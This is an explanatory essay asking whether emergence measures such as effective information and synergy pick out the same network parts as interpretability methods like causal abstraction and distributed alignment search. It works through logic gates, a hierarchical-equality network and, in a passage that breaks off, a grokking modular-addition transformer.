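# Do information-theoretic measures of emergence pick out the same parts of a neural network as interpretability methods?

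## What emergence measures select and what interpretability methods find

A neural network consists of many simple numerical units joined by weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs its task well, but nobody specifies how it should solve the task, and a list of its weights, often billions of numbers, explains very little. Researchers in two fields look for simpler descriptions of such systems. In complex-systems science, which studies systems such as brains, markets and weather, theorists have proposed measures of emergence. Some measure how much the parts of a system do only in combination, and others measure how much more precisely causes determine effects when the system is described in less detail. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine the parts of a trained network to try to recover the steps of its computation. Few people have directly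 tested whether the two approaches single out the same things inside a network.

Interpretability research often begins with a behaviour that someone has already noticed, whereas researchers can compute some emergence measures without knowing what the network is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) includes among the field's goals predicting when a model might learn a particular ability and monitoring models for signs of dangerous cognition, both of which would benefit from such a measure. If high emergence scores reliably led to the parts that carry out a capability, researchers could score a new model and inspect its high-scoring regions before anyone had thought of a test for the capability. Otherwise, a high score would describe the statistics of the network's activity without showing what the network computes with it.

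### Effective information

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, identify two prominent quantitative theories of emergence. The first, which the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and co-workers introduced in 2013, rests on a quantity called effective information, or EI. To measure it, one puts a system into each of its possible states equally often, by outside intervention, and records what follows. EI is the mutual information between the interventions and their effects, that is, the number of bits by which knowing the state one set reduces one's uncertainty about the outcome. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, writes it as an average over the n states:

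EI = (1/n) · Σᵢ D(Eᵢ ‖ E)

Here Eᵢ is the probability distribution over effects after setting state i, and E is the average of these distributions over all states. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one distribution is from another. A state contributes a lot to EI if setting it makes the distribution over effects very different from the average.

An AND gate, whose output is on only when both inputs are on, illustrates the calculation. Its four input states are 00, 01, 10 and 11. If each is set with equal probability, the output is off three-quarters of the time. Setting 00, 01 or 10 raises the probability of "off" from 0.75 to 1, so each of those states contributes log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits. Setting 11 raises the probability of "on" from 0.25 to 1, so it contributes log₂(1/0.25), or 2 bits. The average contribution is 0.811 bits.

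The input can also be described by a single macrovariable with two values, "both inputs on" and "not both on". This is a coarse-graining, which assigns 11 to the first value and 00, 01 and 10 to the second. Hoel treats an intervention on a macrostate as an average over the detailed states it contains, so setting "not both on" means setting 00, 01 and 10 a third of the time each. Interventions set each macrostate half the time, so the output is on half the time, and EI is 1 bit. The coarse description has an EI 0.189 bits higher than the detailed one, which Hoel and colleagues call causal emergence.

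Most of the fifteen ways of grouping four states give a lower EI than full detail, so coarse-graining does not raise EI by itself. Grouping by the first input alone (00 with 01, and 10 with 11) gives only 0.311 bits. Grouping by the number of inputs that are on (none, one or two) gives 0.918. Only grouping by whether both inputs are on reaches 1 bit, the maximum for a two-valued output. This is also the variable a person would say the gate responds to. Anyone who believes EI is a guide to computation would hope to find the same agreement repeated inside a large network.

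Noise and convergence both lower EI at the detailed level. Noise makes the effects of a state uncertain, and convergence means that several states lead to the same effect. The AND gate has no noise and loses information only through convergence. The same is true of a network of six AND gates that Hoel analyses, whose EI rises from 2.43 bits to 3 at the best coarse scale. Another of Hoel's examples has eight states, seven of which jump at random among themselves while the eighth always returns to itself. Grouping those seven into one state raises EI from 0.55 bits to 1.

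The AND gate result also depends on how interventions are weighted. The state 11 receives a quarter of the interventions at the detailed level but half at the coarse level, where it is called "both inputs on". If its weight stayed at a quarter, the coarse description would again score 0.811 bits and the gain would vanish. The whole gain therefore comes from spreading interventions evenly at each level separately. Hoel (2026) acknowledges in *Quantifying emergent complexity* that some researchers have criticised this choice, and proposes a successor theory.

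To apply these measures to a neural network, researchers must also choose the micro-units, the smallest parts that the analysis counts. These need not be physically fundamental; *Consilience in Causation* notes that a neuroscientist's microscale might be individual synapses. Researchers must then check that the macrovariable behaves as a variable in its own right. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) requires that the coarse description reproduce the system's dynamics at its own level, and that a macrostate be able to stand in for the detailed states it summarises. The number of possible groupings also grows very quickly with the number of states. Four states can be grouped in fifteen ways, but ten neurons that are each on or off already have 1,024 joint states, so in any realistic network researchers have to approximate the search over groupings.

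### Synergy and the decomposition of information

The second theory has no need of a coarse-graining. It starts from a target, such as a network's output or its next state, and asks how the information about that target lies distributed among the parts. Williams and Beer proposed the underlying method, partial information decomposition (PID), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, it splits the information into four amounts:

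I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

I(X₁; Y) = redundancy + unique₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₂

Redundancy is information that each source gives on its own, unique information comes from one source only, and synergy is information that the sources give only when taken together. The mutual informations I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y) and I(X₁, X₂; Y) can be computed, but they give only three equations for four unknowns (redundancy, synergy and the unique information from each source), so one unknown must be defined separately. A common choice defines redundancy as the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Synergy is then I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + redundancy.

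An XOR gate's output is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. If the inputs are independent and evenly random, together they determine the output and give 1 bit of information about it. Either input alone leaves the output at even odds and gives 0 bits, so redundancy is zero and all of the information is synergy. For an AND gate with the same inputs, the two together give 0.811 bits and each alone gives 0.311, because a single 0 is enough to show that the output is off. Redundancy is 0.311 bits, neither input has any unique information, and the remaining 0.5 bits are synergy.

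| Gate | Both inputs together | Each input alone | Redundancy | Synergy | Best gain in EI from coarse-graining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.189 |
| Copy of both inputs | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*All values in bits, with redundancy taken as the smaller single-source information.*

XOR is the textbook case of synergy, but the last column shows no causal emergence for it, because its four input states already give the full bit. Maximising EI does not even single out the obvious variable, "the inputs differ", because the ungrouped description has the same EI. "Emergence" is therefore not one thing, since the two families of measure give different results even on a two-input gate.

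The bottom row shows a weakness in the redundancy measure. If the output copies two unrelated input bits side by side, nothing in the mechanism combines them, yet the formula assigns 1 bit of redundancy and therefore 1 bit of synergy. The two inputs carry the same amount of information, but about different halves of the output. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (Harder, Salge and Polani, 2012) objects to the original Williams and Beer measure on this ground. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the smaller-of-the-two rule has the same flaw.

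Better rules exist, but Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. Several of the properties that people want from a redundancy measure contradict one another, so no measure can have them all. Researchers disagree even about the AND gate. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) argues that two independent inputs cannot share information, which sets redundancy to zero and lowers synergy to 0.189 bits. Harder and colleagues reply that the gate itself creates the overlap, because a 0 on either input is enough to show that the output is 0. Their answer seems more natural here, though it does not settle which measure suits a network with thousands of units.

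Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, accept that the choice is open. They point out that the smaller-of-the-two rule is standard for Gaussian variables and gives an upper bound on redundancy for other variables. By the formula above, an upper bound on redundancy also makes the synergy an upper bound, so a study that uses this rule may overstate the synergy of a group of components. One of the emergence tests they describe uses the joint future state of two parts as its target. Under this rule, two parts that each stayed the same and had no influence on each other would reproduce the copy gate and score as synergistic.

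The number of terms in the decomposition grows so fast with the number of variables that Riedl and Rosas call the full version intractable for six or more. Studies of large networks therefore tend to compute synergy for pairs of components and rank each component by its average synergy, so they can miss a component that matters only in a group of five.

### What interpretability researchers look for

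Most large language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer in turn reads this vector and adds to it. Within a layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and neurons, units that each output a single number, transform the vector at one position. The numbers that all of these produce on a given input are the network's activations.

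Neurons, attention heads and layers turn out to be poor units for studying a network. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input (polysemanticity), and that attention heads do the same. Many researchers therefore work with features, which are properties of the input that a network represents. A feature is usually represented as a direction in the space of the network's activations, and the property is present to the extent that the activations point that way. Researchers use the term loosely, though, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that "feature" may also mean an individual neuron or a node in a circuit.

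The leading explanation for why a network spreads a feature over many neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions as long as only a few are active at once. The directions that represent the features then cannot all be perpendicular, but the interference between them stays tolerable.

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to recover such directions. An SAE is a second, small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its first layer, the encoder, computes how strongly each dictionary entry is active. Its second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the original activations from those entries, and a penalty in training keeps most entries at zero. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) uses an SAE with 32,768 entries for a residual stream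 of 512 dimensions, or 64 entries per dimension. Researchers disagree about how well the entries correspond to features the network actually uses.

This choice of parts also matters for emergence measures, as a toy model in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates. The model rotates two binary inputs by 20 degrees to produce the values of two intermediate units, so each unit mixes both inputs. The output unit undoes the rotation and computes AND. The first intermediate unit is 0 for input 00, about 0.34 for 01, 0.94 for 10 and 1.28 for 11.

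The synergy between the two intermediate units is zero. Each unit takes a different value for each of the four input pairs, so either unit alone reveals both inputs and carries the full 0.811 bits about the output, and redundancy is 0.811 bits. Along the two rotated directions that carry the original inputs, synergy is again 0.5 bits, although the network performs the same calculation. Noise in the units would make the first result less extreme. EI over the four joint states is the same in both cases, because a rotation only relabels them. Riedl and Rosas concede that the theory does not specify what counts as a part, which in a language model could be a neuron, a head, an expert module or a layer.

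Besides the features a network represents, interpretability researchers look for the circuits that produce its behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines a circuit as a minimal computational subgraph responsible for a given task, where the graph consists of the network's components and the connections between them. The standard way to find a circuit is ablation, which removes a component's contribution to see what depends on it. Geiger and colleagues list several versions, which replace the component's activation with zero, its average over a dataset, a noisy copy or its value on some other input. To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate every connection outside it and check that the behaviour survives. Ablation can show that a network uses a component, but not how the network uses it.

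Causal abstraction is an attempt to answer the "how" with some rigour. Geiger and colleagues define it as a relation between a network and a simpler causal model, a small set of named variables with rules that connect them. An alignment matches each variable of the simple model to a cluster of the network's internal variables and maps the cluster's values to that variable's values. It may leave some internal variables unmatched. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if every intervention on a matched cluster has the effect that the simple model predicts.

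Researchers check this with interchange interventions. Suppose a network should output "on" when inputs a and b are both on, or when c is on. The simple model has an intermediate variable M, "a and b both on", and its output is "M or c". Researchers first run the network with a and b on and c off, and it outputs "on". They then run it with only b on, copy the activations that supposedly carry M, and insert them into the first run. M and c are now both off in the simple model, so it predicts "off". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases, across many pairs of inputs, in which the network's output matches the simple model's prediction.

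The map from a cluster's values to M's values is a coarse-graining in the sense that EI requires, since it sends 11 to one value and 00, 01 and 10 to the other. Causal abstraction and EI therefore use the same mathematical object here, but they arrive at it differently. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes M and a test accepts or rejects it. The fully detailed description also passes the test, and the theory doesn't rank either description above the other. EI needs no proposal from a researcher because it selects a coarse-graining by ranking the candidates. The exact form of causal abstraction also contains no probabilities, so a change in how often each state occurs can alter EI but not the result of the causal abstraction test.

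### Three ways to match

Apart from that overlap, the methods return objects of different kinds, and each asks something different of the person using it.

| Method | What it returns | What the researcher supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising EI | A grouping of states | Micro-units, their states and an effect to measure |
| PID | An amount of synergy for a set of components | The components, a target and a redundancy measure |
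| Sparse autoencoder | A list of directions | Activations on a large body of inputs and a dictionary size |
| Circuit analysis | A subgraph of the network | A behaviour and a way of ablating |
| Causal abstraction | A verdict or an accuracy for a proposed model | The simple model and its alignment with the network |

A grouping of states and a list of directions are different kinds of object, so a claim that two methods "agree" must specify how they agree. There are three kinds of agreement to distinguish.

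Two methods **match in variables** if they give macrovariables that each determine the other's value on every input considered. For the AND gate, maximal EI gives the variable "both inputs on", which matches the variable M above. The number of inputs on determines M but doesn't match it, because when the inputs are not both on, the number could be zero or one. Matching in variables is the most demanding of the three kinds of match, and it applies only where both methods produce a variable.

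An emergence measure and an interpretability method **match in components** if they select the same neurons or heads more often than chance. If one picks 10 of a network's 100 heads and the other picks 20, they would share 2 heads on average if their selections were unrelated, so an overlap of 2 is no evidence of a match, but an overlap of 8 is considerable evidence. Two methods that both favour the middle layers will overlap more than random draws from the whole network would, so a fair comparison draws its random heads from the same layers. An SAE's directions can be compared this way only after someone assigns each direction to particular neurons or heads.

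The parts selected by the two methods **match in effect** if intervening on either selection changes the network's behaviour in the same way. Equal damage to a single task is weak evidence of a match, because ablating enough of any network damages its performance on every task. The two interventions should harm and spare the same tasks, and they should remove similar amounts of the network.

Two methods can match in one way but not in others. Suppose a behaviour depends on one head passing information to a second. One method might select the first head and another the second. Ablating either head would abolish the behaviour, so the selections would match in effect but have no component in common. In the rotated AND model, a neuron-by-neuron analysis and a search for directions would both select the same two intermediate units but disagree about what those units encode.

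## A network that compares two pairs of objects

The AND gate has no intermediate steps, so a fairer first test is a small trained network whose task has a natural intermediate step. Psychologists have long used one such task, hierarchical equality, to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects a, b, c and d, and the correct answer is "true" if the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) both match or neither does. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false.

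Most people would solve this in two steps, first working out w, whether a equals b, and x, whether c equals d, and then the answer y, whether w equals x. A network that gives the right answers may do something else. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the task and developed a method called distributed alignment search to find out whether it computes w and x.

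### Searching a layer for w and x

The network has three layers of 16 units each, or 32 in a second version. Each object is a random list of numbers. In the smaller version each list has four numbers, so the two pairs of objects make up 16 inputs. After 1.92 million training examples, the network answered perfectly even on objects that were not in its training data, so it had not simply memorised which objects match.

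Earlier tests of causal abstraction relied on the assumption that each variable of the simple model occupies its own group of neurons. Distributed alignment search instead looks for directions in a layer's activation space, each of which may combine the activations of all the layer's neurons.

1. The researchers write down a simple causal model, here the one with w and x, and choose a layer and a number k of dimensions for each variable.
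2. They draw a base input and a source input and work out what the model predicts after a swap. Say the base is (A, A, B, C), so that w is true, x is false and the answer is false. The source is (D, E, F, F), where w is false. Taking w from the source makes both comparisons false, so the predicted answer becomes true.
3. They run the network on both inputs and multiply the layer's activations by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the space without stretching it. In the rotated coordinates, one set of k numbers stands for w and another set of k for x.
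4. They overwrite the base input's w coordinates with the source's, rotate back, and let the rest of the network run on the altered activations.
5. They compare the network's answer with the model's prediction and adjust the matrix by gradient descent to make the two agree more often. The network's own weights stay frozen, so this training changes only where the researchers look for w and x.

The final score is the interchange intervention accuracy. Guessing gives about 0.5, because the two answers are equally common in the data.

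| Simple model and method | Dimensions per variable | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w and x, learned rotation | 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| w and x, learned rotation | 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| w and x, learned rotation | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| w only, learned rotation | 8 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of object a, learned rotation | 8 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| w and x, best window of neurons | – | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
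| w and x, rotation rounded to single neurons | – | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

*Interchange intervention accuracy in Geiger and colleagues. The learned rotations are for the network with 16 units per layer.*

In the first layer, the network behaves exactly as the two-step model predicts when w and x are each given 8 dimensions, which together use up the whole layer. With only 2 dimensions each, accuracy is already 0.97. By the third layer it is at chance, presumably because the network has by then combined the two comparisons. The 32-unit network gives similar results, with 0.99 in the first layer. These figures are the best of three runs and come from the examples used to fit the rotation, which inflates them slightly. However, a 16 by 16 matrix has little capacity to memorise 640,000 examples.

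The subspace for w might still have held the identities of a and b, with the comparison made later. Geiger and colleagues checked this by training a second rotation inside that subspace to find the identity of a, and got 0.50 to 0.51. The same check gave the opposite result in a language model that they trained to judge whether one sentence entails another. A subspace in that model appeared to hold the relation between two words, but it split almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.98) into two subspaces that each held one word.

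The neuron-based baselines are weaker than they look. The brute-force search tried only 32 of the hundreds of millions of possible alignments, all runs of neighbouring neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with a better search, which adds one neuron at a time, choosing whichever helps most. Alignments to single neurons still generally did worst, so w and x seem to lie along directions that mix neurons.

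The researcher still has to choose the number of dimensions, k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies a follow-up method to the language model Alpaca. This method learns the boundaries between subspaces along with the rotation, but someone must still propose the variables.

### What the emergence measures select

Nobody appears to have computed an emergence measure on this network, but the simple model is small enough to do by hand. The step from w and x to y is XOR with its output flipped. As with XOR, the four joint states of w and x give the maximum 1 bit of EI, and merging them into two, "w and x agree" and "w and x differ", does not change this.

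Raw EI therefore gives no reason to keep w and x apart. Yuan and colleagues describe a normalised version, often used to compare descriptions of different sizes, which divides EI by the logarithm of the number of states. This gives 0.5 for the four states of w and x and 1 for the two states of y, so the score is higher when w and x are merged into y, the variable they were meant to explain.

The variables do even worse when taken one at a time. Grouping the four states by w alone puts one "true" answer and one "false" answer in each group, so setting w leaves y equally likely to be true or false, and EI is 0. The same holds for x. Of the fifteen ways to group four states, only the two above reach 1 bit. The groupings by w and by x tie for the lowest EI with the grouping that puts all four states together.

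PID treats the same arithmetic differently. If the four joint states of w and x are equally common, the whole bit is synergy, as it was for XOR, and this is the most synergy two binary variables can have. Unless unique information can be negative, the choice of redundancy measure doesn't matter here, because redundancy cannot exceed the 0 bits that w gives on its own.

However, PID gives this result only once someone has supplied w and x. It might give a very different result if computed over the layer's 16 neurons. In *Emergence as the conversion of information*, Varley and Hoel (2021) built a coarse-scale XOR from logic gates that were not themselves XORs, and found the coarse description more synergistic than the gates. Similarly, no single neuron in the equality network has to compute an equality, and the rotated AND model showed that synergy can vanish when a system is divided into the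 wrong parts.

### Why EI returns the output

The tie between four states and two follows from a general fact about noise-free maps. Suppose a map sends n input states to k possible outputs and involves no chance. As *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) shows, EI splits into two terms:

EI = H(E) − (1/n) · Σᵢ H(Eᵢ)

H is the Shannon entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a distribution in bits. The first term is the entropy of the average effect, and the second is the average entropy of the separate effects. The same formula applies to grouped inputs, with groups in place of states.

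The average effect is a distribution over k outputs, so its entropy is at most log₂ k. The second term is never negative, so EI cannot exceed log₂ k for any grouping of the inputs. A grouping reaches this bound only if each group leads to a single output, which makes the second term zero, and every output has the same number of groups, which makes the average effect uniform. The coarsest grouping that reaches the bound therefore always has k groups, each containing all the inputs that lead to one output.

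This explains why maximizing EI gave the variable "both inputs on" for the AND gate. That variable is the gate's output, and maximizing EI would also give the output of any other noise-free gate. It also means that, for the equality network, EI measured from the inputs to the answer depends only on which answers the network gives. A network that compares the pairs and a lookup table with the same answers would have the same EI and the same best macrovariable.

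### Aiming EI at the hidden layer

An obvious remedy is to measure EI only up to the layer that holds w and x. Suppose there are ten possible objects, which makes 10,000 inputs. If one sets each input equally often, a pair matches one time in ten, so w and x each have an entropy of 0.469 bits and EI is 0.938 bits. The joint state of w and x has four values, so EI can be at most 2 bits. The coarsest grouping that reaches this bound sorts the inputs by those four values, which are the right classes, and it raises EI by more than a bit.

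But this calculation takes "the joint state of w and x" as its target, so somebody must already have found w and x in the layer. If the target is the layer's raw activations, the answer may change completely. Sutter and colleagues report signs that the first layers of such networks still carry the identity of object a, even though their alignment maps could not isolate it. If every input produced a distinct pattern of activations, EI at full detail would be log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, which is the maximum. Four groups of inputs can give at most 2 bits, so EI would favour the full detail and would not pick out w and x.

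Even with the right target, EI gives four states but not the two binary variables they form. Its formula contains only the probabilities with which states lead to effects, so shuffling the states' names doesn't change EI.

| Joint state | w: a equals b | x: c equals d | y: the pairs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | no | yes |

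Any two of the three columns identify the state, so the layer can be described equally well as holding w and x, w and y, or x and y. The rule linking the columns is also the same in each case, since the remaining column is "yes" exactly when the other two agree. Some theorists would say it is correct not to prefer one of these factorisations. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* requires a coarse-graining to be more than a renaming before it can count as emergence, and adds that the best coarse-graining for a given measure need not be unique. But for someone who wants to know what the network computes, finding that a layer holds two separate comparisons is different from finding that it already holds the answer and one comparison.

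Unlike y, which depends on all four objects, w depends only on a and b, and x depends only on c and d. EI can therefore recover w and x if the researcher splits the input into these pairs. When c and d are held fixed and only a and b are set, the layer moves between only two of its four states, and the coarsest of the best groupings of the settings of a and b is w. Doing the same with c and d gives x. However, the researcher must already suspect that the objects come in those pairs.

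Synergy also breaks the tie between the three factorisations, because only w and x have any synergy about the answer. In the other two, y alone gives the full bit. A rule of choosing the most synergistic pair would be correct here, but it would wrongly pick w and x for a layer that had already worked out the answer and stored it next to w, since such a layer has the same four states. The rule's success on this network is therefore weaker evidence that it works in general.

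### Can maximising EI distort the causal facts?

The groupings that EI has selected so far have been accurate but unhelpful descriptions. Eberhardt and Lee (2022) argue in *Causal Emergence* that EI can also select inaccurate ones. They object to the averaging in Hoel's definition, both across interventions and within each macrostate.

A system of three states illustrates both of their objections. State P always stays at P, and state Q always stays at Q. State R moves to P one time in ten and to Q otherwise. EI is 0.792 bits at full detail. Merging Q and R raises it to 0.855 bits, the highest value of any grouping.

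Yet setting Q never leads to P, while setting R leads to P with probability 0.1. The merged state gets the average, 0.05, which is wrong for both. Eberhardt and Lee call such an intervention ambiguous. Their example is total cholesterol, which combines HDL and LDL. These have different effects on the heart, so an instruction to raise total cholesterol doesn't specify which one to raise.

Their other objection is that merging states before running the system can give a different result from merging them afterwards. If the detailed system starts in Q or R with equal probability, the probability of being in P is 0.05 after one step and stays there, because R empties in that step and nothing leaves Q. If Q and R are merged first, the two-state description assigns a 5% chance of moving to P at every step, so the probability of being in P is 0.0975 after two steps and 0.92 after fifty. The coarse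 description has the higher EI but is badly wrong about where the system ends up.

The referees disagreed in their published reports about how much this matters. One defended the measure because it concerns only total causal power, which makes some insensitivity to meaning acceptable, but the same referee thought the even spread of interventions was arbitrary and responsible for much of the framework's result. Another thought the ambiguity was a serious fault, because causal models assume that how one sets a cause does not change its effects, and a merged state whose members have different effects breaks that assumption.

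The equality network mostly avoids this distortion. It is deterministic, and by the argument above no grouping that reaches log₂ k mixes inputs with different outputs, so setting "the pairs agree" has an unambiguous effect on the answer. Its effect can be ambiguous only for other targets. If a second output read off w alone, "the pairs agree" would cover one state in which that output is true and another in which it is false, and EI towards both outputs together would keep all four states separate. The distortion would matter in practice if someone estimated EI from noisy activations, or from a few neurons at a time with the rest left to vary, because effects would then look random.

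### Three repairs, applied to w and x

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025), the successor theory, drops the search for a single best scale. It scores each scale by adding its determinism (how reliably a state determines what follows) to its specificity (how far different states have different effects) and subtracting 1. The result equals the normalised EI already described. The theory then moves from full detail through increasingly coarse groupings and credits each scale with whatever it adds to the score.

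It also discards scales whose dynamics do not agree with those of the detailed system, which would rule out the merger of Q and R. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* points out that grouping all states into one also passes consistency tests, but the scores handle that case. Hoel still spreads interventions evenly over the states of each scale, arguing that this treats every state equally as a possible alternative. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) found that the choice of distribution matters less than critics feared, except for the overall EI under the distribution the system itself produces.

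For the step from w and x to y, the new theory agrees with the old one and adds detail. The four joint states have a determinism of 1 and a specificity of 0.5, which gives a score of 0.5. Merging the two "agree" states raises the score to 0.58, and merging the two "differ" states as well raises it to 1. Grouping by w or by x scores 0. Under the new theory, the four-state and two-state scales therefore both contribute, but the two-state scale is y, and neither w nor x contributes on its own.

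*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the theory from a single path to the full hierarchy of groupings. A scale gets credit only if it adds something over every scale beneath it, as Hoel explains in *I Figured Out How to Engineer Emergence* (The Intrinsic Perspective, 2025). This version has the best chance of finding w and x, because it can return several scales at once, and w and x are each a grouping in the hierarchy.

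If the first layer is treated as a system whose four joint states persist from one moment to the next, each state leads with certainty to its own effect, so the four-state scale scores 1. The scales that merge only two of the states also score 1, as do the groupings by w, by x and by y, which lie one level further up. None of these coarser scales gets credit, because none adds anything to the scales beneath it. The remaining hierarchy contains the four joint states and some partial groupings of inputs on the way up to them, but it doesn't show which binary variables the states form. If the rule were relaxed so that ties counted, y would qualify just as w and x would.

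Some methods that learn a coarse-graining from data add a different safeguard. They require the macrostate, once translated back into detail, to predict the system's next detailed state to within a set error. How much this helps depends on what counts as the detailed state. If it is only the network's answer, y predicts it perfectly and w and x remain superfluous. If it is the activations of the second layer, and those still differ between "both pairs match" and "neither pair matches", then y is no longer enough and the macrostate must keep all four values. That would be an improvement, but it still would not recover w and x as separate variables, since a translation that works for w and x works just as well for w and y after relabelling. If the second layer also carries traces of which objects appeared, four states will leave an error, and how much extra detail survives will depend on the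 tolerance the researcher sets.

### Is causal abstraction any stricter?

These arguments assume that distributed alignment search was right about w and x. Sutter and colleagues dispute that the method can establish this without a further assumption. Geiger and colleagues allowed only rotations as the map from activations to variables, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map, however complicated. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any such map is allowed, then under fairly mild conditions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm that solves it.

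The main conditions are that each layer still distinguishes all the inputs and that, for every possible answer, each layer has some activation pattern that produces it. These are enough because a sufficiently flexible map can in effect look up which input a layer's activations came from and compute whatever variable the algorithm calls for. After a swap, the map can translate the result back into an activation pattern that yields the predicted answer, so the map carries out the algorithm and the network only reads out the result.

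Sutter and colleagues got near-perfect accuracy for w and x in all three layers of the equality network when they replaced the rotation with a flexible map, so the results no longer placed the two comparisons specifically in the first layer. They still reached over 80% on a network with random, untrained weights, which cannot do the task. In a harder test, language models had to name the person who receives something in a sentence about two people, and the flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models.

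There are two reasons to think a successful map can still tell us something about a network. First, the proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that one can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In the language test, accuracy collapsed when the names differed from those used to fit the map. Second, rotations do much less well on networks that have learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues tested random networks as a control and found that a rotation could not push accuracy above chance when the layer was small. It began to succeed when the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, so the control is weaker evidence for very wide networks. For the equality network, a perfect score in a trained layer of 16 units, against chance in an untrained one, is good evidence that the rotation found something training put there.

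Restricting the map to rotations also selects one of the three factorisations, which EI could not do. If the four joint states are the corners of a square, with w along one side and x along the other, a rotation can align its axes with the sides. Replacing one coordinate then moves the network to an adjacent corner and flips a single comparison. The answer y is the same at opposite corners. No rotation can give y its own coordinate that can be swapped while w stays fixed, because the swap would put the network somewhere other than a corner, in a state that no input produces, though a curved map could easily do it. The choice of w and x over w and y therefore rests on the assumption that networks store variables along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues lean towards this assumption but say they cannot justify it formally.

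### Whether the two approaches agree

The variables match only partially. EI measured to the network's answer returns y, which determines neither w nor x. EI measured to the first layer, with the joint state of w and x as its target, returns four classes that correspond one-to-one with the values of that joint state, so the two variables match jointly. They match separately only if the researcher first splits the input into its two pairs. Synergy ranks w and x above the alternatives, but only once the four states are known.

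Distributed alignment search selects no particular neurons to compare with those an emergence measure picks out, because the perfect alignment uses the whole first layer and the smaller ones use directions that run across many neurons. One could still test whether synergy among the neurons is higher in the first layer, where one can find w and x with a rotation, than in the third. That would take an afternoon of computing, and nobody seems to have done it.

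In effect, the two agree only on the final answer. Setting y to "the pairs agree" has the same result as setting w and x both to true or both to false. But an interchange intervention can replace w without changing x, and whether that flips the answer depends on x. No single setting of y can reproduce this.

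## Networks trained on modular addition

Geiger and colleagues already knew which variables to look for in the equality network. Modular addition is a harder test of agreement because few people would have guessed the algorithm that researchers found in trained networks. A separate group has measured synergy between neurons while networks learned the same task, so there are results from both approaches for nearly the same system.

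In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to P − 1, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by P, written (a + b) mod P. With P = 113, for example, the correct output for 100 and 50 is 37. Researchers train the network on some of the pairs and test it on the rest.

Networks trained this way often show grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. The network soon memorises its training pairs and answers them all correctly, but it fails on pairs it has not seen. Thousands of steps later, it begins to answer those correctly too.

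### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of the pairs for P = 113. It generalised after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. They then worked out from its weights and activations how it adds:

1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, represents a by cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/P, for a few whole-number frequencies k. This places a at an angle on a circle. The network does the same for b.
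2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these waves to add the angles, using identities such as cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)·cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)·sin(wₖb).
3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c a score, the sum over frequencies of cos(wₖ(a + b − c)). This is largest when c equals a + b mod P.

The network needs no separate step to take the remainder, because an angle that passes a full turn comes back to where it started. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. This network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

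Several kinds of evidence support this account. The embedding has appreciable strength at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network make significant use of only five of these. The matrix that turns neuron activations into output scores consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. A simple formula in waves of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance in each of 433 of the 512 neurons, and for 44 of these neurons, that frequency is 14.

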